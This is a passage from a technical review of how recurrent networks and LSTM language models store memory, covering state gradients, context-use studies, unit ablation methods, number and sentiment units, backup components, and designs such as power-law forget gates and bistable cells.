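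where $e_{t-\tau}$ is the embedding of the word $\tau$ steps earlier. $G_\tau$ is a table with one row per unit and one column per number in the embedding. A standard method, singular value decomposition, finds the direction in which a small change to the embedding moves the cell state most, and the factor by which it does so. This factor, the largest singular value, measures how strongly the state still depends on the old word. Before comparing directions, Verwimp and her co-authors rescaled the embeddings so that they varied equally in all of them.

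They first tried the method on an artificial task where they knew what the network had to remember. Each block of 16 symbols began with one new random symbol, followed by 15 copies of the symbol that had opened the previous block. The influence of a new symbol on the state fell at first, rose again as the time to repeat it approached, and dropped sharply after step 32, when the network no longer needed it. Forget gates can only shrink a stored value, so the rise probably came from feedback between units. Unit 5 in the constructed example would add a similar rise to a measurement of the whole layer.

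In a 256-unit network given newspaper text, a word's influence faded quickly, but more slowly than an exponential. With random weights the decay was exponential, as in Ohno and Kumagai's untrained networks. After more than 40 words, about five directions in the embedding accounted for nearly all the remaining influence, so the network kept only a few properties of a distant word. The influence of rare words generally lasted longer than that of common ones. Exponential fits gave a time constant of about 1.5 words for "the" and 9 words for "congressional". The difference between singular and plural nouns faded gradually and had less influence than the other two noun properties tested.

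State gradients could also show which units carry a property. Multiplying $G_\tau$ by the direction that separates singular from plural nouns gives a vector with one number per unit, the effect of grammatical number on that unit's cell state. Verwimp and colleagues report the norm of this vector, which doesn't show whether the effect is in one unit or spread across all 256.

Gradients and difference traces can give different results because a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a word is a much larger one. The feedback unit in the earlier example settles at either 0.89 or −0.89. If the first word decides between the two values, the difference trace never fades. But a small push away from either value is multiplied by about 0.6 at each step, so after 20 steps the gradient is about 0.00004, even though the unit still holds the value set by the first word. A gradient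 that fades quickly is therefore poor evidence that a network has lost a yes-or-no fact.

In *Visualizing memorization in RNNs*, Madsen (2019) took gradients of the output instead of the state. His networks, with 600 units in each layer, predicted the whole word from the characters typed so far. For each prediction, he measured how strongly the correct word's score depended on each earlier character. Madsen argues that plots of single cells, like those of Karpathy and colleagues, are good for finding a feature but not for judging memory in general, because the result depends on which feature the chosen cell follows.

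An LSTM and a GRU had almost the same accuracy on this task, at 51.4 and 52.0 per cent, but they used context differently. When "grammar" appeared for the second time in a passage, the GRU predicted it from one letter, while the LSTM needed at least four. When the LSTM had only the first letter of "schools", its gradients reached back over almost the entire sentence, but its predictions were wrong and had little to do with the earlier words. The old input affected the output without improving the prediction. These are individual examples from one set of trained networks, and Madsen doubts that the ranking of the two designs would hold elsewhere.

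### How much context a language model uses

Another way to measure memory is to remove or disturb the earlier text and see how much worse the predictions become. Khandelwal, He and colleagues did this in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), using three-layer LSTMs trained on news and on Wikipedia articles. They compared each model's perplexity when it was given only the last $n$ words before the word it had to predict with its perplexity when it was given all the earlier text. The gap shrank to 1 per cent at about 150 words for news and 250 for Wikipedia. Training had used stretches of about 70 words, so the models, like the quote unit, learned to use context from well beyond the text covered by a single training update.

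Distant words contributed differently from near ones. Shuffling all words more than 50 back had no effect on the predictions, but replacing them with random text did. Khandelwal and colleagues conclude that the models keep a rough impression of the topic. A further test supports this. When the word being predicted had last appeared more than 50 words back, deleting that earlier occurrence raised perplexity by 2 per cent, whereas deleting all the distant text raised it by 12 per cent.

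These figures are upper limits on how much context the models need, because the models were not trained to work with a short context. Limiting the context to 13 words raised perplexity by 25 per cent in this study, but by about 8 per cent in earlier work that trained a model under that restriction.

Differences between the models may explain why one uses 200 words of context while most units in the other forget within three. The model that Chien and colleagues studied may have gained nothing from context beyond a sentence. But both results could also hold for a single network. An average gain of 1 or 2 per cent from distant text could come from a few slow units, or from small differences that remain in many units long after falling by half. A record of the topic also depends on many words together, so changing one word would move it only slightly, and a paired test could class the units that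 hold it as having no response.

### What a lasting difference proves

If a unit still differs between the two runs after 200 steps of identical input, its state depends on the early input that was changed. Recurring cues in the later input can't explain the difference, though they might explain the behavior of a unit that seems to follow quotation marks. The result applies only to the sequences tested and doesn't show whether the unit kept the value itself or received it from another unit.

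A lasting difference also doesn't prove that the output uses the unit. The output layer might give the unit a weight of zero, or the unit's output gate might be closed whenever the network has to answer. Two units that hold the fact might each show a sustained step, but their effects on the output might cancel. Comparing the network's answers in the two runs shows whether the event affects the output, but not which units are responsible, because the event changed many units at once.

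## Removing units to see which ones the network needs

A researcher can test whether a network depends on a unit by switching the unit off and measuring how much worse the network performs. This is called ablation. The network isn't retrained afterward, so the rest of it can't learn to compensate.

### What to put in the unit's place

The output layer and the other units still receive a number from an ablated unit, so the researcher has to choose that number. Zero ablation uses 0, and mean ablation uses the unit's average over many inputs. Counterfactual ablation uses the unit's value on a different input, such as a sentence with a plural subject instead of a singular one.

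*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of Transformers, splits a component's value into an average and a deviation that depends on the input, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta$. The average is the same for every input, so it can't hold a memory, but the network may still rely on it. If a unit is always at 0.8, training may have adjusted other units to that constant, so zeroing the unit could do a lot of damage even though it stores nothing.

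The choice also matters for units that do store something. Suppose a unit's hidden state $h$ is −1 after a singular subject and 0 after a plural one. The network chooses the singular verb if $-2h - 1$ is positive, the plural verb if it is negative, and one of the two at random if it is zero.

| Replacement for $h$ | Score, singular subject | Score, plural subject | Accuracy, singular | Accuracy, plural |
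|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | 100% | 100% |
| Zero | −1 | −1 | 0% | 100% |
| Mean (−0.5) | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Value from the opposite sentence | −1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

With zero ablation, the unit seems to matter only for singular subjects, because 0 happens to be its normal value for plural ones.

In an LSTM, the researcher also has to choose whether to zero a unit's cell state $c$ or its hidden state $h$. Both have the same effect on the rest of the network if the ablation lasts the whole sequence, since $c = 0$ gives $h = o\tanh(0) = 0$. The effects can differ if it lasts only part of the sequence. Zeroing $h$ during the gap does almost nothing if the output gate is already closed, but zeroing $c$ for a single step erases the memory.

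Zero and mean ablation can both put a network into states that it never reaches in normal use. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives this as the reason zero ablation often produces noisy results. Even so, the choice of method sometimes doesn't change the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all three methods on a 32-billion-parameter Transformer. With each method, removing the neurons linked to one type of task hurt performance on that type more than removing neurons linked to other types did.

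### Two units for grammatical number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019), Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues applied zero ablation to Gulordava and colleagues' next-word model, the 1,300-unit network in which Chien and colleagues later measured timescales.

The researchers generated sentences from fixed patterns, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then switched off each of the 1,300 units in turn and repeated the test. Switching off either of two units in the second layer, 776 and 988, had an unusually large effect on accuracy. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with a dash where it fell by less than 10 per cent.

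| Example | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
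| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| Natural sentences collected by Linzen and colleagues | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

These were the only units whose removal consistently brought accuracy in the hard conditions down to around chance, although 63.7 per cent is noticeably above chance. Selection from 1,300 candidates can't explain the result, because with 600 sentences per condition, even the largest of 1,300 chance fluctuations would be only a few percentage points.

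Removing unit 776 hurt performance only on sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 hurt it only on sentences with singular subjects, so Lakretz et al. called them the plural unit and the singular unit. Zero ablation would produce this pattern if each unit stays near zero when the subject has the other grammatical number, as in the constructed example. Inserting unit 988's singular value into a sentence with a plural subject might well cause errors on plural sentences too.

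Removing unit 988, the singular unit, had little effect on the natural sentences, so testing only ordinary text would have revealed just the plural unit.

### From subject to verb

Recordings of the gates show how the singular unit works in a sentence such as "the boy near the cars greets". At "boy", the forget gate closes and clears the old value. The input gate, which opens only for a singular subject, lets the unit store a negative number. Over the next three words, the forget gate stays near 1 and preserves that value. The input gate is closed by the time the network reads "cars", so the plural noun can't overwrite the stored value. At "cars", the last word before the verb, the output gate opens, and the unit's output weights raise the probability of singular verbs and lower that of plural ones. The plural unit works the same way, with singular and plural reversed.

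Contrary to this scheme, the input gate is still partly open at the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number. The delay in closing the gate affects the stored value. Just before the verb, the singular unit's cell state is below −1. A single write to a cleared cell can't take it below −1, so the unit must have written more than once.

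The difference between the singular and plural recordings is a short, sustained step response. In this sentence, the unit keeps the subject's grammatical number for only three words after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues call units 776 and 988 "long-range" because they retain the number past another noun, not for hundreds of steps.

### Short-range units

Removing any single unit did little damage to the network's performance on simple sentences such as "the boy greets", so other units must also carry the subject's number. To look for them, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the number from all units except 776 and 988. They trained it on the network's state at the subject and applied it to the state at later words.

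The probe worked well until the second noun, where its area under the curve (AUC) fell to zero. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation of singular from plural and 0.5 means guessing, so zero means the probe was consistently wrong. The units had switched to encoding the grammatical number of the latest noun, which in these sentences was always the opposite of the subject's.

The researchers identified ten such short-range units. Removing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random groups of ten, as did removing them along with units 776 and 988.

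When the intact network chose the wrong verb, the two long-range units almost always still held the correct grammatical number. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the short-range units outweighed them at the output. If so, some agreement errors occur even though the long-range units hold the correct number, and error rates alone would overstate how often the network loses this information.

### Storing and controlling

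The number units need a signal that controls when they keep a value and when they store a new one. Lakretz and colleagues looked for the source of this signal by using all the hidden states to predict how deeply each word was nested in the sentence's structure. A small group of units had unusually large weights in this prediction. On most of the tasks with an intervening noun, removing this group reduced accuracy more than removing random groups of the same size did.

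One member of the group, unit 1150, has a cell state that rises between the subject and its verb and drops sharply afterwards, even if the sentence has another verb in between. Its weights into the forget gates of the number units, 776 and 988, are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average, and its weights into their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which protects the stored number. After the verb, it becomes negative and pushes the gates the other way.

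Ablation can make a controlling unit look like a storage unit. Suppose a storage unit's forget gate is $\sigma(9g - 2)$, where $g$ is the hidden state of a controller. When $g = 1$, the gate is 0.999. Removing the controller sets $g$ to 0 and lowers the gate to 0.12, so less than 0.2 per cent of the stored value remains after three words. The network fails, even though the controller has the same value for singular and plural subjects and so holds no information about number.

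Counterfactual ablation can distinguish the storage unit from the controller. The researcher runs "the boy near the car" and "the boys near the car" and exchanges one unit's values between the runs. Exchanging the storage unit's values switches the verb between singular and plural. Exchanging the controller's values changes nothing because they are the same in both runs. Exchanging the values of a unit that copies the stored number would also switch the verb, so the researcher also tries exchanging values for just one step midway between the subject and the verb. After that step, a storage unit still holds the wrong number, while a copying unit returns to the right one.

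The evidence that unit 1150 controls the number units, 776 and 988, comes mainly from its weights and the timing of its activity. Removing it alone did not affect the network as much as removing 776 or 988, which is surprising if it controls both. Other syntax units may take over, or the gates' biases and other inputs may be enough without it. Recording the gates of 776 and 988 with unit 1150 switched off would help settle this.

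### Twenty Italian networks

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, tested whether the result held beyond one English network. They took an Italian network of the same design and trained 19 more that differed only in their random starting weights. In each network, they ranked all 1,300 units by how much damage removing each one alone caused, then removed the top unit, the top two, and so on up to the top ten.

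When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, removing two units reduced average accuracy to chance, and every network reached chance before the fourth removal. Removing more units reduced accuracy to about 10 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so these networks were defaulting to the singular.

In 19 of the 20 networks, the top-ranked unit had the same gate pattern as the English number units. Seven of these units stored both singular and plural, one as a positive value and the other as a negative one. Gender was also concentrated in a few units. When an adjective had to agree with a distant noun, removing one unit sharply reduced average accuracy, and removing three reduced it to between 52 and 56 per cent.

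### Nested sentences

If only one or two units can carry a noun's grammatical number past other nouns, the network should fail when it has to carry two numbers at once. Lakretz and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids...". The network has to keep the number of "son" until "avoids" while also keeping the number of "girl" past "fathers" until "loves".

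When the two subjects differed in number, the network did worse than chance on the inner verb because it usually gave that verb the outer subject's number. It did much better on the outer verb, although that verb is farther from its subject. It scored above chance on the inner verb when no extra noun separated that verb from its subject, a case the short-range units can handle. The network made almost no errors when one subject–verb pair ended before the next began.

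This is a good test of the sparse-code account because the researchers derived the prediction from the ablation results and tested it on the intact network. In a parallel experiment, 61 Italian speakers also made more errors on inner verbs than on outer ones but stayed slightly above chance in the hardest case. However, *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021) found a similar failure in networks that have no LSTM units, so the failure is consistent with a sparse store but doesn't require one.

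In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) trained much smaller LSTMs, with at most 32 units per layer, on an artificial language full of nested sentences. They removed each unit in turn from one of these networks. No single removal greatly reduced accuracy on the innermost verb, which again suggests that the network stores short-range information redundantly. But removing unit 23 reduced accuracy on several of the outer verbs to near chance when their subjects were singular.

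With three nested subjects, unit 23's hidden state separated singular from plural for each subject just before the matching verb. It stored whether the earlier subjects were singular or plural as smaller differences within the same value, much as one decimal number can hold several digits. This worked with two filler words between the nouns and verbs. With twelve filler words, the unit no longer clearly separated singular from plural for the outer subject, even when there were only two subjects. One unit can therefore hold several facts, and removing it destroys them all.

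### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found what looked like an even clearer case of a fact held in one unit. They trained a 4,096-unit multiplicative LSTM, a variant whose recurrent weights change with the current input, to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then ran the network over labelled reviews and trained a classifier on its final cell states to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

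A simple threshold on one unit's value correctly classified the sentiment of 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews, against 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost everything the network had retained about sentiment, and OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) made the same claim to a wider audience. The network generated mostly positive reviews when the researchers fixed the unit at 1, and mostly negative ones when they fixed it at −1.

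The two accuracies don't establish their conclusion, because adding the other 4,095 units to the classifier would also improve it very little if those units held a second copy of the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested for such a copy by deleting the sentiment neuron from the classifier's inputs and retraining the classifier.

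| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowered performance by less than 1 percentage point on all datasets but one, where performance improved slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each using 100 randomly chosen units. Most performed better than the sentiment neuron alone, although each set had only about a 2 per cent chance of including it. Sentiment could therefore be read both from that one unit and from weak signals in many others.

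This retest is not an ablation of the running network. The classifier had a chance to learn new weights for the remaining units, whereas the language model's own output layer did not. It is therefore possible that the language model relied heavily on the sentiment neuron when predicting text and made little use of the other traces. Each study answers some of the questions that the other leaves open:

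| Question | Test | Number units | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this unit carry the information? | Read it from the unit alone | Yes | Yes |
| Is it the only unit that does? | Train a new classifier on the other units | Not settled | No |
| Does the running network need it? | Remove it without retraining | Yes, past an intervening noun | Not tested |

Lakretz and colleagues trained their probe on the network's state at the subject, so it is unsettled whether only the number units store the subject's number by the second noun. A probe trained on the state at the second noun might detect the number in other units, stored in a different form.

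Donnelly and Roegiest also found that the network's final state depends heavily on the latest words. Adding "Wonderful" to the end of every test review cut accuracy on the Stanford data from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. On the IMDB reviews, which are about ten times longer, one added word hardly changed accuracy, but ten lowered it to 50.30 per cent. The classifier's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network retains information from the start of a review.

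Later research on Transformers has focused less on single units. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one direction in the activation space, which can combine many units, captures most of the sentiment information.

### When two units hold the same bit

Ablation can miss a storage unit if another unit holds the same information. Suppose units A and B both hold 1 if the answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The network answers yes if their sum is positive, answers no if it is negative, and guesses if it is zero. Setting either unit to zero doesn't change the sign of the sum, so the network guesses only when both are removed.

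| Removed | Sum when the answer is yes | Sum when it is no | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | −2 | 100% |
| A | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| B | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Removing one unit at a time suggests that neither matters, but removing both destroys the memory. Each single removal halves the margin, which is visible in the sums but not in the accuracy. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, likewise notes that when a model is already near 100 per cent on a task, accuracy can hide a large loss of confidence, and recommends measuring the probability of the correct answer instead. Several of the easy agreement tasks are in this range, so some single units may matter more for them than the accuracies suggest.

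Even a graded measure can miss a backup that becomes active only when the main component fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) study a known case in GPT-2 small, an early Transformer. Three attention heads, components that copy information between positions in the text, help the model choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence. Removing all three reduces its preference for the right name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

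### The cost of removing groups

The obvious remedy is to remove units in groups, but the number of possible groups grows very quickly with group size. A network of 1,300 units has 844,350 pairs and about 365 million triplets, and each would need its own run over the test sentences, so researchers need a way to choose which groups to test. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) ranks neurons and then zeroes a growing share from the top or bottom of the list. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes other shortcuts, including a search that extends only the most promising groups and a method that clusters correlated neurons before removing them. Researchers can also group units by their place in the wiring, as with the controllers and integrators of Chien and colleagues, or by a range of time constants, as in work by Mahto and colleagues.

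The ranking used for the Italian networks orders units by how much damage removing each one alone causes, so it can miss redundant units. Two perfect duplicates would both rank near the bottom and might never enter the group. The method worked for grammatical number because the top units were not fully redundant.

Gong and colleagues propose a search for backups that needs less computation. The researcher first removes a component already known to matter, then measures how much more damage each remaining component does when it is removed as well. Starting from unit 988, this would take about 2,600 runs in a network of 1,300 units. In GPT-2 small, the method separated the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, while the best method that examined only the intact network reached 0.67. The search has to start from a known component, so it won't find a group whose members all look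 unimportant when removed alone.

### Controls for an ablation result

Huang also shows that an ablation can easily remove the wrong thing. An existing program was supposed to switch off one attention head at a time in GPT-2 small, but it zeroed a slice of the output after the model had mixed the heads together. The corrected program's results had a correlation of only 0.06 with the original results, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. This mistake is less likely in a standard LSTM, where each unit's hidden state is a separate number, but it could still happen in versions that mix the hidden states through an extra layer before passing them on.

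Huang then chose the five most important heads using half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing them hurt performance far more than removing random heads. But the evidence that they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic was weak, and it became weaker in a larger rerun.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found the same problem on a larger scale, across five Transformers and six tasks. They identified the attention heads and larger blocks that each task seemed to use. With one of their two selection methods, removing a task's own components reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those chosen for other tasks. For sets of individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 points. Their conclusions were the same when they used mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

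The two English number units do well by this standard, because removing unit 776 lowers agreement accuracy for plural subjects but not singular ones, and removing unit 988 does the reverse. General disruption would be unlikely to produce opposite effects. The agreement tasks don't show whether the units also matter for other kinds of prediction. To find out, a researcher would have to remove them and measure next-word prediction on ordinary text, especially for words unrelated to number.

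## How training and task decide whether memory sits in a few units

Removing units from a trained network shows which ones it depends on, but not why its memory is stored in them. To find out why, a researcher can change the forget gate, the initial biases or the task before training, then check where the new network stores its memory.

### A forget gate that follows a power law

In *Slower is Better* (2021), Chien and colleagues replaced the exponential decay of an LSTM unit's stored value with a power law. A unit that stored a value at step $k$ still has this share of it at step $t$:

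$$(t-k+1)^{-p}$$

Each unit learns its own exponent $p$ between 0 and 1. The smaller the exponent, the more of the value survives.

For the decay to follow this curve, the forget gate has to depend on how long ago the unit stored the value. Each unit therefore carries a reference time $k$ as well as a cell state. A reset gate $r$, which depends on the current input and the previous hidden states, moves the reference time to the present when it opens:

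$$
k_t = r_t\,t + (1-r_t)\,k_{t-1}, \qquad f_t = \left(\frac{t-k_t+1}{t-k_t+\varepsilon}\right)^{-p}, \qquad i_t = 1-f_t
$$

The constant $\varepsilon$, set to 0.001, keeps the training gradients finite. With $p$ at 0.41, the forget gate falls to 0.06 when the reset gate opens, so the unit discards most of what it held and writes a new value. If the reset gate then stays shut, the forget gate rises by itself, to 0.75 after one step, 0.96 after ten and 0.996 after a hundred. The input gate closes by the same amount, so new inputs also change an old value less.

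| Share of a stored value left after | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, $p = 0.41$ | 75% | 37% | 15% | 11% | 8% |
| Power law, $p = 0.19$ | 88% | 63% | 42% | 37% | 31% |
| Constant forget gate, 0.97 | 97% | 74% | 5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Constant forget gate, 0.995 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 37% | 8% |

A power-law unit loses a lot in the first few steps and very little later. With $p$ at 0.19, it falls below half of its first value after 38 steps, so it would fail the test for a sustained step in the earlier five-unit example. Yet it retains as much as a unit with a constant gate of 0.995 at step 200, and almost four times as much at step 500.

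### Which units hold the list

Chien and colleagues tested the power-law network on the copy task. It learned to hold the list of ten symbols at delays of 200, 500 and 1,000 steps. A plain LSTM learned the task at a delay of 200 steps but failed at 500.

The reference times show which units could be holding the list. At a delay of 200, about 25 of the 128 units did not reset until recall began, and at a delay of 500, about 20 did not. These units also had relatively small exponents. The others reset almost constantly. In a further experiment, the delay varied between sequences, and the network used the same small set of units each time, holding their reference times until the signal arrived. It had evidently learned to wait for the signal instead of counting steps.

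The 25 waiting units make up only a fifth of the layer, but the task requires nearly that many. The list contains 30 bits, so either some of these units hold graded values or other units store part of the list.

To test whether the waiting units mattered, Chien and colleagues picked 100 of the 128 units at random and removed them five at a time. At a delay of 200, accuracy fell more slowly than in a plain LSTM. When they removed the waiting units first, accuracy fell faster than under random removal. This is good evidence because those units had already been identified from their reset gates, without considering how much damage removing them would do. The researchers report the same advantage over a plain LSTM at a delay of 500, but that comparison means little if the plain LSTM hadn't learned the task.

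The average exponent across units was 0.41 in the network trained with a delay of 200 and 0.19 in the one trained with a delay of 500. The longer delay requires a lower exponent, since a unit with an exponent of 0.41 would keep only 8 per cent of a value over 500 steps. The difference is statistically strong ($t = 6.9$, Cohen's $d = 0.87$), but the test seems to compare the units of just two trained networks, because these statistics are consistent with 128 values per delay, one for each unit. Most of those units weren't holding the list.

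These results come from a modified LSTM. Its reset gate tends to divide the units into those that hold their values and those that constantly overwrite them, and a unit that keeps nearly all of its old value can write almost nothing new. A standard LSTM has separate forget and input gates, so a unit can keep an old value and add to it at the same time. The experiment doesn't show that a standard LSTM would also store the list in a fifth of its units.

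### Long memory from the starting biases

A gentler way to lengthen memory is to leave the equations alone and change only where training starts. In chrono initialization, the method that Tallec and Ollivier proposed in 2018, each unit draws a random number $u$ between 1 and $T_{max}-1$, where $T_{max}$ is the longest gap the network should bridge. The starting biases are then

$$b_f = \ln u, \qquad b_i = -\ln u$$

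These biases give the unit a time constant of about $u$ steps, and the slowest units also write the least. Training can then change both biases.

Chien and colleagues set $T_{max}$ to one and a half times the delay, so for a delay of 200, the time constants start spread evenly from about 1 to 299 steps. About two-thirds of the units begin with a time constant above 100 steps. If the bias starts at 1 instead, every unit begins with a time constant of about 3 steps. With chrono initialization, an LSTM learned the copy task at all three delays. At a delay of 200, however, randomly removing units hurt its performance more than that of either the power-law network or the plain LSTM. Chien and colleagues conclude that chrono initialization leads to a distributed code, which makes the network fragile.

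The starting values make a distributed code plausible because they let dozens of units bridge the delay before any training, so there is little to gain from concentrating the list in a few of them. But a loss of accuracy when units are removed is weak evidence for a distributed code, since such a code can withstand removal better than one that relies on a single unit. Suppose a layer of 128 units stores one yes-or-no fact. If a single unit holds it, removing five units at random destroys the fact 4 per cent of the time, and average accuracy is 98 per cent. If all 128 units hold equal shares and the output layer adds them up, removing five leaves 96 per cent of the signal, and accuracy stays at 100 per cent.

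A distributed code becomes fragile when its units have little spare capacity. In the copy task, each unit might carry part of several symbols, so removing it would disturb all of them, whereas removing a unit from a sparser code might affect only one or two. That would fit the result, but there is another possible explanation if removing a unit meant setting it to zero. Slow units add up the same filler input for 200 steps and may settle far from zero, so zeroing them would also remove a constant that the rest of the network relies on.

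Removing the chrono network's units in order of importance would help test whether its code is evenly distributed. If it is, the order should hardly matter. Chien and colleagues compared ordered with random removal only in the power-law network, where they used the reset gates to set the order, so their interpretation of the chrono network remains a reasonable guess.

### Fixing the timescales of a language model

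A layer can also produce a power law when each of its units forgets exponentially, provided that the units forget at different rates. Mahto and colleagues worked out the mix of time constants that this requires. If $s$ is the distance in words and $d$ the exponent of the power law, then

$$(s+1)^{-d} = \int_0^\infty P(T)\,e^{-s/T}\,dT, \qquad P(T) = \frac{T^{-d-1}e^{-1/T}}{\Gamma(d)}$$

$P(T)$ is the relative frequency of each time constant $T$, and $\Gamma(d)$ is a constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. This is an inverse gamma distribution, with many fast units and a long tail of slow ones. The researchers chose a power law because the statistical dependence between words in real text falls off with distance in roughly that way.

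In such a layer, the number of units that store a fact falls as time passes. If three units with time constants of 3, 30 and 300 words store the same value, they keep 19, 85 and 98 per cent of it after 5 words. After 200 words, the slowest keeps 51 per cent, the middle one 0.1 per cent and the fastest nothing, so the fact is stored almost entirely in one unit.

Mahto and colleagues trained an LSTM on newspaper text and estimated each unit's time constant from its average forget gate value. The estimates ranged from 0 to 150 words, with more than 90 per cent below 10, and an inverse gamma distribution fitted them well. The researchers then trained the same network on artificial text in which each word depended only on the word before it. This time, a distribution with a narrow peak at about half a word fitted better than the inverse gamma. The architecture and vocabulary were the same, so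 the slow units must have developed in response to the longer dependencies in real text.

Next they set the time constants themselves. In the second of three layers, they gave the 1,150 units forget-gate biases that matched an inverse gamma distribution and kept them fixed during training. About 80 per cent of these units' time constants were below 20 words, and the rest ranged up to the thousands. All the first-layer units had time constants of 3 or 4 words, and the third layer trained as usual.

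The time constants estimated after training correlated strongly with the assigned ones, even though training could still change the forget gate's weights from the input and the hidden states. The researchers also ablated single words in the input and tracked the resulting difference in the cell state, averaged over groups of 100 units. The difference lasted longer in groups with longer assigned time constants. This links the forget gate's bias to retention in a trained network with feedback, a link that the exponential-decay formula alone can't establish. The averages don't show how much individual units within a group varied.

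Without fixed biases, which layer holds information longer can depend on the training text. In the same measurements, the first layer of the ordinary LSTM held differences longer than the second after training on the newspaper text, but the second held them longer after training on Wikipedia articles. In the network with fixed biases, the second layer held them longer after training on either text.

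Fixing the biases also improved prediction, lowering perplexity on the newspaper text from 61.4 to 59.7. The gain was largest for words that occurred fewer than 100 times in the training data and absent for the most common ones. Ordinary training had apparently produced fewer slow units than the network could use. Mahto and colleagues also switched off the second-layer units in groups of 50. Removing slow groups worsened predictions of rare words most, while removing the fastest groups worsened predictions of the most common words. With 50 units in each group, a few of them could still account for most of its effect.

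### Units with two stable values

Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, went further and designed a layer in which no unit can pass information to another. Each unit updates its hidden state by

$$h_t = z_t\,h_{t-1} + (1-z_t)\tanh(Ux_t + a_t h_{t-1})$$

Here $z$ sets how much of the old value the unit keeps, and $a$, which lies between 0 and 2, sets how strongly the unit reinforces itself. Both depend only on the layer's input and the unit's own state. With no input, the unit drifts back to zero if $a$ is at or below 1. If $a$ stays above 1, the unit has two stable values (0.86 and −0.86 when $a$ is 1.5) and stays near one of them indefinitely. Vecoven and his co-authors also tested a version in which other units in the layer can influence $a$ and $z$.

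The networks had to report the first number in a sequence after reading a run of random numbers. The table gives their mean squared error, which would be about 1 for guessing.

| Sequence length | Bistable, each unit isolated | Bistable, units influence $a$ and $z$ | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.0009 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 1.00 |
| 600 | 0.16 | 0.0005 | 1.00 |

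The LSTM failed here at a length that LSTMs in other experiments handled easily, and the cause seems to be the training data. In a second task, the network had to remember five marked numbers from a sequence of 400. When the marks could appear anywhere, the LSTM's error was 0.0003. When none appeared in the last 200 steps, its error was 0.99. Many sequences in the first case also had gaps of more than 200 steps, so the LSTM can bridge such gaps. Vecoven and colleagues conclude that LSTMs need some short gaps in the training data before they can learn the long ones. Karpathy and colleagues had suggested something similar for the quote unit.

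Memory held in individual units need not be sparse. A bistable unit stores one bit once it has settled, but the first number in the sequence is a real number. By a standard result in information theory, storing that number with an error of 0.0005 takes at least 5.5 bits, and so at least six settled units, although units that haven't settled yet can hold more than one bit each. Consistent with this, recordings from the task with five marked numbers show that the proportion of units with $a$ above 1 rose in the second and third of the network's four layers as each marked number arrived.

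A single bistable unit can store a yes-or-no fact. In *Using multistability to solve fading memory problems in reinforcement learning*, De Geeter (2021) trained agents to walk down a corridor and turn towards a treasure. The agents were told which side the treasure was on only at the start. In an agent with three bistable units, one unit settled near 1 when the treasure was at the top and near −1 when it was at the bottom. When De Geeter swapped these values halfway down a 100-square corridor, the agent turned the wrong way in both cases. The other two units had different roles, and the value of one dropped sharply at the junction, apparently to signal the end of the corridor.

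### A chain of ten units

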